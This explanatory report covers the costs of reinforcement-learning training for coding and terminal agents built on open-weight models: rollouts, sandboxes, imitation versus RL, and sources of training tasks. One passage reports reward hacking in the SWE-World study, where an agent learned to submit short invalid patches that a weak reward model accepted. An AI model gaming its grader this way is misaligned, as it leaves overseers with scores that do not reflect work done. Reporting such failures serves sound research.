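# What it costs an outside group to train long-horizon agents by reinforcement learning on open-weight models

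## How multi-step agent training works and why its cost matters

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and train further. Such a model may answer questions well but do poorly as an agent, which must complete a job through many actions in a code repository, on a website or in an office program. Developers teach models to do this largely through reinforcement learning. The model tries tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to better scores more likely. How much work and money would it take an outside group to add this training to a model released without it?

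The cost of agentic training affects how much anyone can conclude from testing a model on the day of its release. An outside group, meaning an organisation or person that trains a model someone else built and released, can keep working on it for as long as it likes. Weak scores at release are a poor guide to what people will be running half a year later if this training costs a few thousand dollars, and a better guide if it costs tens of millions.

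Outside groups can train long-horizon agents with reinforcement learning. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, most of them at the cloud company Nebius, started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from GitHub projects, from 11% to 39%. Both figures are pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt. About nine points of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate recordings of successful attempts. These recordings often come from a stronger model, but here they were the model's own. The rest of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

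### The training loop

An environment is the software the model acts in. A task consists of an instruction, a starting state of the environment and a grader. The grader, which can be tests, rules or a judging model, turns a finished attempt into a reward, the number that training is meant to raise. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give examples. In one, the environment is a code repository at a particular commit, the instruction is to fix a bug, and the grader runs the test suite. In another, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb's website, and the grader checks the answer.

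Training repeats one cycle, often a hundred times or more:

1. The system draws a batch of tasks and opens several sandboxes for each. A sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine that holds a fresh copy of the starting state. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) used 16 tasks with 8 attempts at each, so every cycle needed 128 sandboxes.
2. The model acts. It runs on a set of GPUs called the generator and writes an action, say a shell command. A program called the harness passes the action to the sandbox and returns the output, which the model reads before it writes the next action. One complete attempt, with all its actions and the results the model saw, is a rollout.
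3. The grader scores the finished rollout. For a software repair the reward is usually 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
4. The trainer, the GPUs that update the weights, compares the rollouts of each task with one another and shifts the weights towards the better ones.
5. The trainer sends the new weights to the generator, and the next batch begins.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about runs on one or a few GPUs, treats the last step as part of the algorithm rather than as housekeeping. The update formula compares the probability the model now gives each token (a word or piece of a word) with the probability it gave when it wrote that token. If the generator is still running old weights, the two probabilities drift apart. Policy staleness measures this drift as the number of weight updates made between producing a rollout and training on it. Some systems tolerate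 a little staleness so that the generator and trainer can work at the same time.

Verma also says the second step is the slowest. The generator has to write each rollout token by token, whereas the trainer can process a finished rollout in one pass.

### From scores to an update

A reward of 1 means little until one knows what the model usually gets on that task. Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it and uses the model's other rollouts on the same task as the yardstick. With G rollouts and rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i gets the advantage

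Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token the model wrote in that rollout receives the same advantage.

If two of eight rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation of pass-or-fail rewards with k successes in G rollouts as √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8 = 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure a score of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The trainer raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful rollouts and lowers it for those in the other six, in proportion to these scores. A clipping rule limits how far one update can change any token's probability, typically to about 20% either way.

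If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group has then used its full share of GPU and sandbox time without changing the weights. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the strength of a task's update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is highest when half the rollouts pass and zero when all pass or all fail.

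A group of G rollouts carries no signal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of solving the task. *DAPO* (2025) popularised dynamic sampling, which discards such groups and draws more until every group in the batch has both successes and failures. This improves the updates, but whoever runs the training still pays for the discarded rollouts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of rollouts needed to see at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1. Both formulas assume that rollouts succeed or fail independently.

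| Chance of solving the task | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 16 with no signal | Expected rollouts until one success and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | under 0.1% | 3 |
| 25% | 10% | 1% | 4 |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 10 |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 20 |
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 50 |

Task collections contain many tasks that a model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates for a small Llama model and found that 44% of groups of eight attempts would give no training signal. The waste can be larger in agentic training. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, trained the open-weight model GLM-5 on software tasks that proved too easy for it. On average, all rollouts succeeded on 55% of the problems, and the average reward stayed flat. Verma's first run had the opposite problem. Its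 reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task.

Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. According to the table, groups of eight rollouts would mostly be wasted on tasks near that minimum. To learn from those tasks, a team has to pay for many more rollouts of each.

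### One answer against a hundred actions

In training on mathematics problems, an episode ends after the model reads a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* classifies this as a single-step decision problem. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, capped each answer at 1,024 tokens and needed no sandbox.

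To repair a repository, by contrast, the model lists the files, searches for the function in the bug report, runs the tests, makes an edit, finds that a package is missing, installs it, and runs the tests again. It may take a hundred actions before submitting a patch. A task is long-horizon if it takes tens to hundreds of actions, or at least tens of thousands of tokens, before it is scored. The GRPO formula is the same for these tasks, but each number that goes into it costs more to produce.

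First, agent rollouts use many tokens. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained a model in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where the average rollout took 42.5 turns and 10,979 response tokens, over ten times the *DeepSeekMath* cap. Harder software tasks take many more steps. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B once on each of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark and logged 16,708 steps, about 148 per task, and 1.92 billion tokens. That is 17 million tokens per task, or 115,000 per step, which makes sense only if the count includes the earlier history each time the model rereads it. *Explore More, Drift Less* appears to count each token once, so token totals from different papers are not directly comparable.

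Rollout length also changes during training. In the GLM-5 run, tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51, while rollouts in AppWorld got shorter. A budget that multiplies the first day's cost by the number of days could therefore be too low or too high.

Sandbox time is another cost. Most environments run on ordinary CPU servers, separate from the GPUs (Patel and AJ, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), and each sandbox has to stay open while the model generates its next action as well as while that action runs. *Dockerless* (2026) measured an average of 2,308 seconds per rollout in coding-agent training, with grading adding only 41 to 180 seconds. At that average, the 128 rollouts in *SWE-MiniSandbox*'s batch would occupy sandboxes for a total of about 82 hours per weight update, although *SWE-MiniSandbox* itself cut the agent off after 300 seconds. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in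 Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that lightweight containers spend most of their time on setup and on the agent's actions, while more strongly isolated sandboxes take longer to start.

Waiting costs money too, because idle GPUs cost as much as busy ones. GRPO cannot score a group until its slowest rollout ends, and rollouts on long tasks can be very slow. Chen and colleagues saw one take 7,500 seconds, a little over two hours. In their GLM-5 run, the 128 Nvidia H200 GPUs used for training spent 74% of the time waiting for usable rollouts. Liu and colleagues measured 3.77 hours per training step for ordinary GRPO on Qwen3.8-27B, so a hundred steps would take nearly 16 days.

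Finally, the reward gets sparser. As Patel and AJ describe it, the agent takes ten times as many steps but still gets one score at the end. Suppose each of 100 actions has a 1% chance of ruining the result. About 37% of rollouts then succeed, which suits GRPO well. If the chance is 5%, only 0.6% succeed, and about 95 in 100 groups of eight contain no success. Real agents notice and undo many of their mistakes, so this arithmetic overstates the failure rate, but it shows how quickly a task can become useless for training as it gets longer. Even when a group contains both successes and failures, GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, whether it found the bug or searched the wrong folder. Golubev and colleagues expect spreading one score over thousands of tokens to make updates noisy and inefficient.

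Small projects are still possible despite these costs. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that each agentic run with an 8-billion-parameter model took about 72 hours on four H200s, or about 288 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour). The main AppWorld run in *Explore More, Drift Less* used 64 GPUs for 42 hours, about 2,690 GPU-hours, to produce and learn from 259,200 rollouts. Neither figure includes the staff time needed to get the run working.

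Spending money on training does not guarantee a better agent. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 62.7% to 74.5% on one software benchmark, SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, but lowered it from 49.4% to 39.3% on another, Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used GRPO as the baseline for their own method, so a better-tuned run might have lowered the Terminal-Bench score less.

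### The inputs to price

An outside group has to find, build or pay for seven things:

- A starting model. The download is usually free, but the model's size sets the number of GPUs, and its initial success rate decides how many groups carry any signal.
- Tasks and environments, in quantity and at the right difficulty. Golubev and colleagues began with 21,336 public software tasks and kept 7,249 after filtering out broken, unclear and overly complex ones.
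- A reward, which means a grader and the labour of making sure that a high score reflects solved tasks.
- A framework, the software that runs the loop and keeps generator, trainer and sandboxes in step.
- GPUs for the generator and the trainer, including the hours they spend idle and the rollouts that teach nothing.
- Sandboxes, by the hundred or the thousand at once, either on the group's own servers or from a company that rents them out.
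- Staff who can tell a slow run from a broken one, plus the failed runs that it takes to find out.

Spending less on one of these costs can increase another. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate that training uses around $2,400 of compute per task, more than the $200 to $2,000 that several of their interviewees gave as the typical price of a task. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if customers think cheap tasks cost more in the end. Its figure also describes large laboratories, and a small group will spend far less per task. Still, a task that has a faulty grader or can't be solved uses GPU and sandbox time at the same rate as a good one.

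## Deciding whether reinforcement learning is needed and choosing a starting model

Before pricing a reinforcement learning run, an outside group has to decide whether it needs one. It could instead use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train its model, called the student, on rollouts from a stronger model, called the teacher. It can also start with SFT and continue with reinforcement learning. The choice depends mostly on whether a suitable teacher exists and how often the starting model already succeeds.

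### Imitating a stronger model

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent trained by imitation alone. The team, at the non-profit research institute Ai2, started from Qwen3-32B and reports that producing the data and training on it cost about $2,000, or 40 GPU-days.

Their method needs no test suites. The teacher model receives a random function from one of 121 code repositories and a vague instruction to fix a certain type of bug related to it. For the best model, the teacher was the open-weight GLM-4.6. The teacher changes the code and then writes a pull request description, the note a programmer attaches to proposed code. In a second rollout, the teacher receives only this description and tries to reproduce the change. The share of the first patch's lines that reappear in the second is a rough check of quality.

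In experiments with up to 7,400 rollouts, student models did about equally well whether the two patches matched completely or not at all, so Shen and colleagues built their largest training sets from second rollouts that had failed the matching check. They suggest that a student can learn even from a wrong patch how to turn an intention into an edit.

The resulting model solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a context window of about 32,000 tokens, and 54.2% with one twice as long. Qwen3-32B itself solved 24.4% with the shorter one. SkyRL-Agent and DeepSWE, which other groups trained from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning alone, solved 39.4% and 42.2%.

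However, $2,000 is the cost of matching DeepSWE, not of training the 49.5% model. With a slightly weaker teacher that the team ran itself, $75 of data and training gave 33.5%, $1,382 gave 44.0% and $2,987 gave 46.6%. The 49.5% model learned from 25,224 rollouts, which come to about $4,300 at the paper's rate of 17 cents each, before counting the first rollouts that produced the pull requests. Shen and colleagues put the two reinforcement learning runs at about $9,200 and $18,400, so imitation was still much cheaper. None of these figures includes the cost of training the teacher, which its developer had already paid.

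Imitation can also produce a more general agent if the recorded tasks are varied enough. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 100,000 rollouts for the OpenThoughts-Agent project. They tested it on seven benchmarks, including repairing code, working with medical records and analysing company filings. The fine-tuned model averaged 44.8%, compared with 26.9% for the SkyRL-Agent model, 26.7% for DeepSWE and 22.8% for the original Qwen3-32B.

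Much of the 18-point lead probably comes from broader training data rather than the training method. The reinforcement learning models had each practised on about 4,500 software tasks, while the OpenThoughts-Agent data also covered general computer questions. The SERA model also learned by imitation, but only from code repositories, and it averaged 28.1%, barely more than the reinforcement learning models. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the kind of task all four models had practised, the two imitation models still led by 7 to 15 points, though they had also learned from many more examples.

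A stronger agent can be a worse teacher. Raoof and colleagues had five models attempt the same mix of tasks and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 rollouts from each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on the three benchmarks they used, but its student was the worst, averaging 11.9%. The student of a compressed GLM-4.7 averaged 18.2%. Raoof and colleagues do not establish why, but missing reasoning may be one cause. When Shen and colleagues deleted the teacher's written reasoning from the rollouts and left only its tool calls, the student's score fell from 41% to 23%. Companies that sell closed models often hide that reasoning, so an outside group may train a better student from an open-weight teacher that it can run itself.

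### Adding reinforcement learning

Raoof and colleagues also compared the routes on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 100 similar tasks with a more even spread of difficulty.

| Training given to Qwen3-8B | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
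|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Light SFT | 23.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Light SFT, then reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 16.0% | 13.5% | 21.7% |

Reinforcement learning alone gained less than a point on average, which is smaller than the roughly two-point difference between near-identical runs in this project. After light SFT on about 10,000 rollouts, reinforcement learning gained 6.6 points. The model then averaged 27.9% across all seven benchmarks, about the same as the 27.4% of an 8B model fine-tuned on 100,000 rollouts. So reinforcement learning can make up for a shortage of good rollouts.

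These results may overstate the benefit of reinforcement learning. The 21.7% comes from the best of eight sources of training tasks, and three of the others did not improve the model. Raoof and colleagues also lacked the computing power to repeat the comparison at 32B.

Other teams have also used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning on larger models. *SWE-Master* (2026) fine-tuned on about 60,000 instances first. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Tencent, started with Qwen3.5-122B, which solved 43.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. SFT raised this to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 64.0%. An earlier run without SFT stalled at 47.2%, but the lack of SFT may not be the reason, because that run also used different tasks and a pass-or-fail reward, while the successful run gave credit for each test passed.

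SFT can also make a model worse. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models of similar size on each of two sets of recorded rollouts. On Terminal-Bench Lite, the older Qwen3-8B rose from 7.3% to 11.5% with the smaller set and to 16.4% with the larger. The newer Qwen3.5-9B fell from 41.9% to 35.5% with the smaller set and to 31.3% with the larger, though its score on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 hardly changed. Ivison and colleagues blame the larger set's drop on weak teachers. The smaller set came from Qwen3.6-27B, a much stronger model than the student, but about half of its rollouts were failures.

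They therefore trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning directly, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 49.4% to 65.6% in a later version of their harness. They did not try reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, so nobody knows whether its lower starting score would have led to a lower final one. Since SFT did help Yang and colleagues' larger Qwen3.5 model, the problem may be the rollouts rather than fine-tuning newer models. A group can cheaply test its model before and after SFT and go back to the original if the score drops.

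### Measuring the start before paying

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, so more sampling doesn't help if the model never solves a task. If it solves a task only 0.1% of the time, every rollout fails in almost every group, which gives GRPO no learning signal, and a team has to run about 1,000 rollouts to see one success. At the average rollout time that *Dockerless* measured, that would take 641 sandbox-hours.

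An average score is not enough to judge a starting model. A model that scores 10% might have a 10% chance of solving each task, in which case 57% of groups of eight attempts at the same task would provide a training signal. Or it might always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case no group would. A benchmark score can also mislead because the training tasks may be easier or harder than the benchmark.

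The number to measure is the share of training tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A group could draw 200 tasks at random and run the model eight times on each, with the harness, token limit and time limit planned for training. That takes 1,600 rollouts, about as many as were used for six of the 500 weight updates in Ivison and colleagues' runs. If 40% of the tasks give mixed results, the standard error of that share is about 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether to go on.

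A model may still be able to solve a task after failing it eight times, since at 95% confidence its success rate could be as high as 31%. After 128 straight failures, that limit is about 2.3%. More attempts on a few of the unsolved tasks would show whether the model could learn from them with larger groups. Ivison and colleagues used groups of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B still found no solution in roughly 40% of the groups. They did not remove such tasks in advance because screening them with a stronger model would also have cost money.

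The failed rollouts are worth reading because the remedy depends on what went wrong. Sometimes the model can do the task but misuses the harness. Qwen3.5-9B scored 49.4% on Terminal-Bench Lite with Ivison and colleagues' own harness, 44.9% with mini-SWE-agent, 37.9% with Terminus-2 and 29.0% with OpenHands, so changing the harness can raise the starting score by 20 points without training. If the model still writes malformed commands, a little SFT may fix that.

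If the tasks are too hard, easier ones may help. Ivison and colleagues' tasks ranged from a few shell commands to workflows of 30 to 60 commands. Reinforcement learning on this mix raised even Qwen3.5-2B's score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 7.1% to 18.2% without SFT. So a model with a low benchmark score may still benefit from reinforcement learning if it can solve some of the training tasks.

### When no teacher is available

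A student rarely gets far beyond its teacher. In *SERA*, a student specialised in the code of the web framework Django scored 52.2% on Django tasks and its teacher scored 51.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The general model scored 49.5%, below its teacher's 60.8%. If no available model does a job well, a student has no good rollouts to imitate. Shen and colleagues chose imitation partly because their team was small, and they accept that further progress at the frontier may require reinforcement learning.

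A group can instead train a model to imitate its own successes, as Golubev and colleagues did at Nebius in 2025. They ran their starting model ten times on each training task and kept the 6,548 rollouts that passed the tests, 9% of the total. Before fine-tuning, the model's main weakness was badly formatted commands, so they left out the turns that had caused formatting errors. Fine-tuning on the remaining turns raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5%. A first stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 35.7%, and a second, with longer rollouts and harder tasks, raised it to 39.0%.

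This worked because the model could already solve some of the tasks, though not reliably. Given ten attempts at each benchmark task, it solved 31% at least once. Selecting its own successes gave it more practice at tasks it could already solve, but no examples of tasks it had never solved. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit at first, but it collects new rollouts after every update, so tasks that were out of reach can start to produce successes as the model improves. By the end, the model solved 39.0% of tasks in one attempt, more than it had originally solved in ten.

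A group without a teacher may also be able to make its own tasks. Ivison and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B write and repair 3,100 tasks, then trained the same model on them. Its score on Terminal-Bench Lite rose from 49.4% to 62.0%. It reached 65.6% when trained on the full set, which stronger models had written and repaired. They suggest that creating a task can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku puzzle. The method may not carry over to less capable models or to large codebases, where they expect it to struggle.

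### What the released model already brings

Ivison and colleagues applied nearly the same reinforcement learning recipe to five models. Only Qwen3-8B had SFT first.

| Starting model | Terminal-Bench Lite, before | after | Terminal-Bench 2.1, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (SFT, then reinforcement learning) | 5.0% | 17.8% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.1% | 18.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
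| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.6% | 54.3% | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4% | 65.6% | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74.2% | 77.4% | 43.6% | 43.9% |

The starting model mattered more than the training. Without further training, Qwen3.5-9B scored almost three times as high on Terminal-Bench Lite as Qwen3-8B did after both training stages, although Qwen3-8B had a shorter token limit. Qwen3.6-27B, also without further training, beat the fully trained 9B model. Training the 27B model raised its score by three points on one benchmark and made no measurable difference on the other. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to how good the model already was.

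A group that only wants a better agent should therefore test newer and larger releases before training anything. A larger model costs more to run, but the download is free. Waiting can also help. Six months after Golubev and colleagues reported their 39.0% score with a 72B model, Alibaba released Qwen3.5, and the 9B version scored 46.2% on the same benchmark without further training, in Ivison and colleagues' harness.

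The comparison doesn't show how much of this head start comes from agentic training that Alibaba had already done, because Qwen3.5 may also have had better data or a better design from the beginning. Developers' reports seldom help. Raoof and colleagues point out that the DeepSeek-V4 report runs to more than 50 pages but describes the training data in two paragraphs. A proper test would apply the same recipe to two versions of one model, saved before and after the developer's agentic training. Raoof and colleagues used only Qwen3 models and list the unknown contribution of the starting model among their limitations.

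This uncertainty affects how to read published costs. The Qwen3.5-9B result shows what it takes to improve a model that already solved about half of Terminal-Bench Lite. A model released with no agentic training might start closer to Qwen3-8B's level and would probably need SFT and more reinforcement learning to reach the same score. A budget copied from a recent Qwen3.5 run is likely to be too low for it.

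## Obtaining software and terminal tasks

Public code repositories are a good source of training tasks because they record both bugs and their fixes, often with tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Turning those records into tasks takes a lot of computing, but several teams have done it and released their tasks for free. An outside group can download these tasks, build its own from repositories, or have a model invent new ones.

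### From a repository to a task

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, describe how they built OpenSWE, a set of 45,320 Python tasks. Their process has six steps:

1. Choose a change. They look for pull requests that address a reported issue and alter more than the tests, in repositories with at least five stars on GitHub. The code as it stood before the fix becomes the starting state.
2. Rebuild the dependencies. A language-model agent reads the README, package lists and build scripts. Another writes a Dockerfile, a recipe for a container image in the widely used container software Docker. The image holds the code with the right version of Python and the right libraries, and each sandbox for the task starts from a copy of it.
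3. Write the grader. An agent picks the tests that concern the issue, adds new ones if necessary, and puts them in a script that reports pass or fail.
4. Check the grader. The tests have to fail on the old code and pass once the real fix is in place. If they don't, an agent reads the log and asks for a new Dockerfile or script.
5. Write the instruction. OpenSWE takes it from the text of the issue. Some other teams have a language model expand descriptions that are too short.
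6. Filter by difficulty. The open-weight model GLM-4.7 attempted each task four times, and Fu and colleagues kept the tasks that it solved once or twice.

About 572,000 pull requests went through the first five steps, which took about two weeks on 64 machines. About 8% became working environments, and roughly 9,000 of those, or 1.6% of the pull requests, passed the difficulty filter.

Many repositories fail at the second step. Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) explain in *EnvAgent* that no single file lists everything a project needs. A package list may leave out a system library, or two libraries may need different versions of a third. Fixing one error can cause another, and each attempt reveals only the errors it reaches. Old projects may also depend on packages that are no longer available online.

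An image that builds can still be wrong. Cheng and colleagues warn that a test suite may silently skip tests when an optional package is missing. The issue and the tests may not match. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the issue requires a check of a full commit hash, but the test uses the first seven characters. In another, the issue gives the file and the string to change, which leaves the model almost nothing to work out.

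A stricter final check can catch some of these faults. *POSEIDON* (2026), which turns scientific code into tasks, describes an audit that runs the reference solution twice to see whether the output is the same. The audit also checks that the grader accepts this output and rejects at least two wrong ones. Of 600 audited environments, 573 passed every check.

### What OpenSWE cost

Fu and colleagues estimate that they spent $891,000 on building the environments and $576,000 on filtering them by difficulty. The table shows each cost per environment built and per environment kept, with roughly 9,000 kept.

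| Item | Total | Per environment built | Per environment kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $865,000 | $19.08 | $96 |
| Storage | $13,000 | $0.29 | $1.44 |
| CPUs | $7,000 | $0.15 | $0.78 |
| Network and image registry | $6,000 | $0.13 | $0.67 |
| All construction | $891,000 | $19.66 | $99 |
| Sampling and curation | $576,000 | $12.71 | $64 |
| Total | $1,467,000 | $32.37 | $163 |

The 64 machines that built and tested the images had no GPUs listed, so the GPU spending presumably went to running DeepSeek-V3.2, the model behind the agents. Running the containers cost very little by comparison. The total cost therefore depends mainly on the size of the model that writes the Dockerfiles and how many attempts it takes.

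The $163 figure is slightly too high because the curation money also paid for attempts at 18,800 tasks from SWE-rebench, an older set. The cost falls to about $144 per environment that survived the filter if only OpenSWE's share of the attempts is counted. Both figures are below $200, the low end of the usual price per task according to Barber and Denain's interviewees.

A group that downloads OpenSWE pays none of this, but it still has to store the images and check them. Storage, network and registry together cost Fu and colleagues 42 cents per environment, so 5,000 environments would cost about $2,100 at the same rate. The group should check the environments by running each reference fix in its own sandboxes. When Fu and colleagues did this with SWE-rebench, 12% of its 21,300 environments did not work.

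The difficulty filter is harder to reuse. Fu and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for GLM-4.7 because they wanted its successful rollouts for imitation. A smaller model might learn more from the tasks they discarded as too easy. Their sampling cost at most about $2.25 per rollout. At that rate, the trial of 1,600 rollouts suggested earlier would cost up to $3,600, and screening 5,000 tasks with four attempts each could cost $45,000. The trial would cost less with a small model. A group can also skip the screening, as Ivison and colleagues did.

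### Agents that build containers

A cheaper model might reduce the largest cost. In *DOCKSMITH*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on recordings of agents building containers. On Multi-Docker-Eval, a benchmark of this skill, the share of tasks for which the model produced a working environment rose from 19.5% to 39.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, scored 37.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.5%. The fine-tuned model used about 30% more input tokens per task than DeepSeek-V3.1, but it should still be far cheaper to run because it activates only about 3 billion parameters per token.

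DockSmith's success rate varied widely by programming language, from 63% on Go tasks and 51% on Python tasks to 20% on C, 19% on Java and 16% on C++. It submitted an environment for 58% of all tasks, but about a third of those submissions didn't work, so checking them by running the tests before and after the fix is essential. Zhang and colleagues have used the model to build more than 30,000 verified environments in over 20 languages.

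Cheng and colleagues instead improved the program around the model. Their system, EnvAgent, uses fixed code for routine jobs such as running Docker and saving logs, and separate agents for planning, writing the Dockerfile and diagnosing errors. With four different models, it built an average of 43.5 working environments out of 54, while the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code averaged 23.5 with the same models. But EnvAgent used 2 to 10 times as many tokens in total, or about one to five times as many per working environment.

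The less successful agent may be better value for a group collecting training tasks, because the group can skip a difficult repository and try the next, whereas a scientist who wants to reproduce one paper needs that paper's code to run. But the resulting tasks will come mostly from projects that are easy to install.

### Planted bugs and generated tasks

A team can also save money by using each container for more than one task. It can plant test-breaking bugs in a working repository instead of looking for old ones, and have a model write the issues. SWE-smith contains 59,136 tasks of this kind. R2E-Gym also uses synthetic tasks, and its commonly used subset gets 4,600 of them from 2,400 images and ten repositories. SWE-Gym, which uses real issues, needs an image for each of its 2,400 tasks.

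Planted bugs can be hard to fix. Ivison and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash attempt each of 250 SWE-smith tasks eight times. It solved 54% on a single attempt and 72% at least once in eight. SWE-smith's main weakness is its lack of variety, since 95% of its tasks are software engineering and few involve the data processing, security or system administration that a terminal agent may also have to do.

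A model can also generate the whole task, including the files, the instruction and the tests. Endless Terminals contains 2,492 such tasks, mostly about handling files. They are now too easy for strong models, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 92% of them with one attempt at each. The tasks are free to download, but being so easy makes them costly to train on. By the end of a run with Qwen3.5-9B, the model solved so many of them on every attempt that each update needed seven times the minimum number of rollouts.

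Ivison and colleagues tried to control the difficulty of the tasks they generated for the Tmax set. For each task, their program picks values for nine properties, including the subject, the programming language, the user's job and the number of commands needed. Gemini 3 Pro then writes the task in one pass. Some tasks include an image, a recording or a compiled program that the agent has to examine with command-line tools. Gemini 3 Flash solved 49% of the Tmax tasks on a single attempt and 60% at least once in eight attempts. Some of the 40% it never solved may be impossible.

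Most of the generated tasks needed repair. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review all 14,601, and it found only 7.7% free of faults. It flagged 76.4% for tests that an incorrect solution could pass and 10.9% for revealing the answer in the starting files. The same model repaired 12,440 tasks, and the team dropped 1,036 others, leaving 13,565. They didn't review the repaired tasks again. Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite after training on the unrepaired tasks and 65.6% after training on the repaired ones.

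Generated tasks can't replace repositories entirely, because a model can't easily write a large codebase from scratch.

### Simulating the container

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids building containers by having language models predict what the code would do. When the agent searches or edits files, an ordinary sandbox carries out the command. When the agent runs a program, a second model predicts the output. At the end, a third model predicts the test results and gives the reward. Unlike the agent, both of these models have access to the correct fix.

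The predictions are useful but often wrong. The open-weight model MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified with real output and 60.2% with output from the better of two simulators. The best reward model judged 77% of patches correctly, and 22% of the patches it approved had failed the tests.

The errors mattered little for imitation learning. A 32B model solved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on 5,700 simulated rollouts and 51.4% after training on the same number of real ones. Reinforcement learning with simulated rewards raised a similar model's score from 52.0% to 55.0%. But when Sun and colleagues used a weaker reward model, the agent learned within about 20 updates to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model wrongly accepted.

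This method still needs some containers, since Sun and colleagues trained the simulators on real output from containers that others had built. It also replaces cheap CPU time with GPU time for two extra models. Its main advantage is that it can use repositories nobody has managed to build. Sun and colleagues collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories without making any container images for them.

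### Which tasks train the best agent

Ivison and colleagues tested thirteen task sets by training Qwen3.5-9B on each with the same recipe. Several start from existing material, such as repositories (TerminalTraj and CLI-Gym) or questions from sites like Stack Overflow (Terminal-Lego and SETA). Others, including TermiGen, LiteCoder and RST, start from prompts or example tasks that a model develops further.

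| Training set | Tasks used | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 5,138 | 52.5% | 15.9% |
| TermiGen | 3,556 | 54.7% | 21.2% |
| LiteCoder | 602 | 56.5% | 22.0% |
| SETA | 4,567 | 59.2% | 26.5% |
| OpenThinker-Agent | 5,000 | 59.4% | 22.7% |
| CalibForge | 5,431 | 59.9% | 26.5% |
| SWE-smith | 59,136 | 60.2% | 27.3% |
| Facet | 6,020 | 61.3% | 28.8% |
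| CLI-Gym | 1,524 | 61.6% | 24.6% |
| Endless Terminals | 2,492 | 62.0% | 28.4% |
| Terminal-Lego | 15,048 | 63.2% | 26.5% |
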